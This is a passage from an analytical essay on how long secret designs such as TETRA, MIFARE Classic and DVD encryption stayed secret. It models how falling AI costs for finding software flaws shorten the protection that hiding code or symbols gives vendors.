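| MIFARE Classic, a contactless card | 1994 | 2007 in part, 2008 in full | Reverse engineering of the chip and its radio signals | Researchers copied transport and access cards |
| TETRA radio encryption | 1995 | 2023 | Reverse engineering of a radio | Five flaws, including a deliberately weakened cipher |
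| Diebold's AccuVote-TS voting software | About 2000 | 2003 | Source code left on an open file server | Researchers found serious flaws, and two states ordered their own reviews |

These secrets lasted from about three years to 28 years. CSS failed early because every program that played DVDs had to contain the cipher and a key, and many people had a reason to take one apart. In October 1999, a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, and two people he knew online released a program that decrypted DVDs. Within weeks, other programmers had shown that the cipher itself was weak.

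The cipher A5/1 protected the calls of about 130 million people in Europe when Biryukov, Shamir and Wagner (2001) studied it. Someone had leaked its approximate design in 1994, and in 1999 a researcher worked out the exact design from an ordinary phone. Biryukov and colleagues then showed that a single PC could recover the key to a conversation in real time. When the phone industry added another cipher, A5/3, in 2002, it published the design.

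KeeLoq stayed out of public view for about 20 years, until a confidential description turned up on a Russian website in 2006. Cryptographers published attacks the following year.

Of the six cases, only Diebold's involves the source code of an ordinary program. According to Scoop, a New Zealand news site, the company's open file server stayed online until about 29 January 2003. In *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System*, Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues (2004) examined almost 50,000 lines of the code and found that a voter could cast many votes without leaving any trace in the machine. Officials had certified such systems without publishing any analysis, and 37 states were using Diebold's equipment. Reviews commissioned by Maryland and Ohio confirmed the findings and showed that many of the problems remained in machines Maryland had recently bought.

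But Kohno and colleagues concluded that outsiders could have discovered and carried out even the most serious of their attacks without the source code. So the leak may have helped the states that bought the machines more than it helped attackers.

### MIFARE Classic

MIFARE Classic is a contactless card, made by the chip company NXP, that people use to open office doors or pay fares. About 200 million were in use in 2008, in systems such as London's Oyster card and the Dutch OV-chipkaart, according to *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008).

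In December 2007, after the cipher had been secret for 13 years, Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz presented some of what they had learned about it by studying the chip under a microscope. Encouraged by the presentation, Garcia and colleagues recovered the whole design within months by observing how cards and readers communicate. A public description of a similar NXP cipher helped them guess some of the details. They could then recover a secret key from a genuine reader in less than a second, using ordinary hardware.

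NXP asked a court to stop the researchers from publishing. The judge ruled against the company on 18 July 2008, according to Radboud University's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic*.

MIFARE Classic cards stayed in wide use long after their cipher stopped being secret. *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards* (2015) notes that NXP never released the cipher's details, but by then researchers were attacking a strengthened version too. In *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards Extended* (2016), Meijer still described MIFARE Classic as the most widely deployed contactless smartcard in the world. Transport companies had another defence, because their central computers recorded journeys and tried to detect copied cards, but an office door lock may have no similar check.

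### TETRA

TETRA is a radio standard that police forces, armies, railways and electricity companies use in more than 100 countries. The European standards body ETSI adopted it in 1995 and published most of it but kept the ciphers secret. Manufacturers had to sign non-disclosure agreements to get them, and had to protect their radios against reverse engineering. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) argue in *All cops are broadcasting* that these rules probably hindered academics much more than attackers.

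The three researchers, who work at the Dutch security company Midnight Blue, bought an ordinary Motorola radio and recovered three of the four original ciphers from it and its firmware. Midnight Blue dates the start of the project to January 2021 and its first contact with the Dutch authorities to 14 December of that year, so the team took less than a year to expose a design that had stayed secret for 26 years.

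One of the ciphers, TEA1, was much weaker than customers believed. It reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits, which leaves about 4 billion possible keys instead of more than a trillion trillion. Anyone who knew the design could see the weakness and try every possible key. Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, told Zetter that export rules had made the reduction necessary (*Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*). He thought 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. Midnight Blue responded by demonstrating its attack on a laptop from 1998.

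TEA1's security therefore depended mostly on secrecy, which also hid the cipher's weakness from the people who relied on it. An ETSI spokeswoman told Zetter that the manufacturers knew about the shorter key and could have advised their customers, but railways and electricity companies could not check the cipher for themselves.

Another of the most serious flaws was in the part of the standard that ETSI had published. Meijer and colleagues say that someone could have found it without access to the secret ciphers, and speculate that the closed parts of TETRA discouraged researchers from examining the rest. If they are right, keeping a small part of a product secret can deter outsiders from reviewing the whole product.

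Repairing the radios took much longer than exposing the ciphers. Dutch guidelines allow six months before researchers publish a hardware flaw, but Midnight Blue waited more than a year and a half because the systems were sensitive and many of their owners were hard to reach. ETSI revised the standard in October 2022 and introduced three new ciphers. It kept these secret too, on what Murgatroyd called the "strong recommendations of governments". A year later, its committee agreed to publish both the old and new ciphers. ETSI (2023) said that public scrutiny lets people find flaws before a design is widely used.

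Some of the repairs have had flaws of their own. In 2025 Midnight Blue reported that ETSI's fix for one of the original flaws did not work (The Hacker News, *Radio Encryption Flaws*, 2025). Murgatroyd had advised users who needed high security to add another layer of encryption. Bokslag (2025) describes a version of that layer that shortens its key from 128 bits to 56.

### Designs that survived exposure

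Some secret designs turned out to be sound. The US National Security Agency designed the cipher Skipjack for the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but gave the government a way to decrypt them. According to Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, the agency kept the cipher's structure secret from 1993, but five well-known outside cryptographers reviewed it that year. The government published the cipher on 24 June 1998. Skipjack scrambles data in 32 rounds. Cryptographers soon found an attack that was faster than trying every key on a version with 31 rounds, but they did not break the full version.

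The system around Skipjack held up less well than the cipher itself. Crypto Museum records that in 1994, while the cipher was still secret, the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to bypass the feature that let the government decrypt calls. As with TETRA, an outsider could find a serious flaw without knowing the cipher.

One of TETRA's own ciphers, TEA3, also remains unbroken so far. Part of its design looked so odd that a cryptographer told Zetter to expect a published attack within a year. After ETSI released the official description in 2024, Alich, Askeland and colleagues carried out the first detailed public study, *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms*, and found several needlessly weak design choices but no practical attack. One of their ideas would have worked against about three quarters of possible keys if a particular input to the cipher had been 32 bits long instead of 29.

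Publishing Skipjack and TEA3 did little harm because neither had a flaw that was easy to exploit, but outsiders broke TEA1 as soon as they saw it. A vendor that hides its source code usually can't tell whether its own product has such a flaw. It can get outside advice without publishing anything, as the review of Skipjack by five outsiders shows, although a private review gives other people less reason to trust the result.

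### What the dates leave out

Garcia and colleagues write that details of a secret system "will eventually become public". The six exposed designs in the table can't establish this, because the table couldn't include a design that is still secret. The six stayed secret for about 13 years on average. If four similar designs from 30 years ago were still secret today, the average for all ten would be at least 20 years, and it would keep rising for as long as those four stayed secret.

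Private discoveries have the opposite effect, making secrecy appear to last longer than it did. An intelligence agency that works out a cipher has good reason to keep quiet, so someone may have broken it before the first published break. Midnight Blue's *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (2023) says that the most capable adversaries probably already had TETRA's specifications, through manufacturers or theft. If one of them got the ciphers in 2000, secrecy had kept them from that adversary for five years, compared with 28 years for the public.

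Midnight Blue has no hard evidence that spies used the flaws, but points out that most such attacks would be difficult or impossible to detect.

The public cases also don't show how hard the designs were to work out. In TETRA's case, most of the 28 years passed before Midnight Blue started its project. A secret can last because nobody with the right skills has spent a year on it, or because those who did said nothing. AI could shorten this wait if attempts took little enough effort that people tried them on products nobody had bothered with before. The shorter wait could matter more than any reduction in the work itself, but nobody can estimate how much from the historical dates.

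### How falling AI costs shorten a delay

The work itself is easier to model. Suppose restricted access multiplies the cost of an attack by *c*, and improvements in AI divide that cost by *g* every year. An attack that costs $100 on an open product then costs $100 × *c* on a closed one today, and $100 × *c* / *g*ᵗ after *t* years. The price is back to $100 when *g*ᵗ = *c*, so the delay in years is

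*t* = ln(*c*) / ln(*g*)

The Windows kernel tests by Kim and colleagues give rough values for *c*. The tests measured how many tokens GPT-6 Sol used before reporting its first flaw in each part of Windows. The median was 160,000 with Ghidra and symbols, 274,000 without symbols, and 651,000 without the disassembler server. If cost is proportional to tokens, *c* is about 1.7 for removing the symbols and about 4.1 for removing the server.

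A value for *g* comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), in which the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, removing the symbols delays an attacker by about 2.5 months, and removing the server by about 6.6 months. Even a restriction that made an attack 100 times as expensive would delay the attacker by only about 21.5 months.

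Other estimates of *g* vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites studies in which AI costs fell by a factor of between about 3 and 1,000 a year, depending on the task and the level of performance. The table shows how much this range changes the delay.

| Yearly fall in cost | *c* = 1.7 | *c* = 4.1 | *c* = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.23-fold (a set of competition mathematics problems) | 5.5 months | 14 months | 47 months |
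| 13-fold (Epoch AI's estimate) | 2.5 months | 6.6 months | 21.5 months |
| 24.5-fold (an easier set of mathematics problems) | 2 months | 5.3 months | 17 months |
| 1,000-fold (the fastest fall cited) | 1 month | 2.4 months | 8 months |

The extra time a vendor gains grows only with the logarithm of the attacker's cost, so a lot of extra effort adds little time. If costs fall 13-fold a year, each doubling of the attacker's cost adds about 3.2 months. The protections that Spence and colleagues tested raised costs 1.5-fold for GPT-6 Astra, which would add about two months, and up to 35-fold for weaker models, which would add up to 17 months.

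### Limits of the calculation

Epoch AI measured the cost of answering benchmark questions, not of attacking software. Attacks also involve renting computers, buying equipment and avoiding detection, and those costs may fall much more slowly, which would make the delays longer.

The values of *c* are also uncertain. None of the runs had the source code, so they measure the effect of losing symbols or a disassembler, not of losing source. With symbols, GPT-6 Sol needed 227,000 tokens to find its first flaw using IDA Pro and 276,000 using Binary Ninja, although it found more flaws in total with these commercial disassemblers than with Ghidra. The increase from 160,000 to 274,000 tokens when symbols were removed is no larger than the difference between disassemblers, so removing symbols may not have caused it.

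The medians also leave out every attempt that found nothing. Six of the 12 attempts without the disassembler server found nothing, and each stopped at 2 million tokens. Counting them would raise the median for all 12 to at least 1.3 million tokens. If nearly all the attempts with Ghidra succeeded, *c* would then be more than 8, and the delay at least ten months.

An attacker with enough money doesn't have to wait. In the main comparison, GPT-6 Sol cost $37 for each flaw it found. Multiplying that by 4.1 gives about $150, which would deter hardly anyone seriously planning an attack. The delay applies only to people who could afford $37 per flaw but not $150. The choice of model made a bigger difference than either handicap, since the cost per flaw in the same test ranged from $11 to $386 across models.

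No finite value of *c* applies to information that an attacker doesn't have and can't work out, such as the code of a booking server that never leaves the company's machines.

A long random key is close to this kind of barrier. TEA1's missing 48 bits would have multiplied the number of keys to try by 2⁴⁸. Murgatroyd told Zetter that computing power had doubled every 18 months, and at that rate it would take 72 years to grow by that factor. Greater skill at reading code doesn't speed up this search, but it does help an attacker find a mistake that makes the search unnecessary, as Midnight Blue did.

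### Comparing the delay with repairs and product lifetimes

A delay is useful if the vendor can find a flaw, fix it and get the fix to its customers before the delay ends. Anthropic reported that open-source maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and Verizon found that organisations took a median of 43 days to finish installing fixes for flaws that attackers were known to be using. If those two steps take about 57 days in total, a delay of 2.5 months would leave the vendor less than three weeks to find the flaw, and a delay of 6.6 months would leave nearly five months.

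Even this is optimistic for the half of installations that took longer than the median.

Microsoft's record shows how quickly a large vendor repairs a closed product. Of the 228 Windows fixes that Kim and colleagues traced, Microsoft released 171 between July and September 2026. A delay of 6.6 months from the December 2025 version they tested would have ended in late June, when Microsoft had released only a quarter of the fixes. Microsoft may have released fixes faster that summer because AI tools were finding more flaws. If so, it might also fix the next version faster.

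Attackers who can't get the strongest models face another delay. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the strongest models by a year or less. That figure is now about a year old and comes from general tests of ability. In the Windows tests, the open-weight models found far fewer flaws than GPT-6 Sol, so they may be further behind at this kind of work. Kim and colleagues did not test the leading models of a year earlier, so their results don't show how many months behind the open-weight models are.

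A one-year lag would be longer than either delay calculated from the Windows tests. It could also add to those delays. An attacker who had to wait a year for an open-weight model as good as GPT-6 Sol, and then another 6.6 months for the cost to fall, would be about 19 months behind. But the wait helps only against attackers who have no access to the strongest models, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

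Devices stay in use much longer than any of these delays last. TETRA's original ciphers were still protecting radios 28 years after ETSI adopted the standard, and MIFARE Classic was still the leading contactless card eight years after researchers broke it. If clinics keep their door controllers for ten years, a delay of 21.5 months covers less than a fifth of that time. For the other eight years, the doors' security depends on whether the company still issues updates and whether anyone at the clinic installs them.
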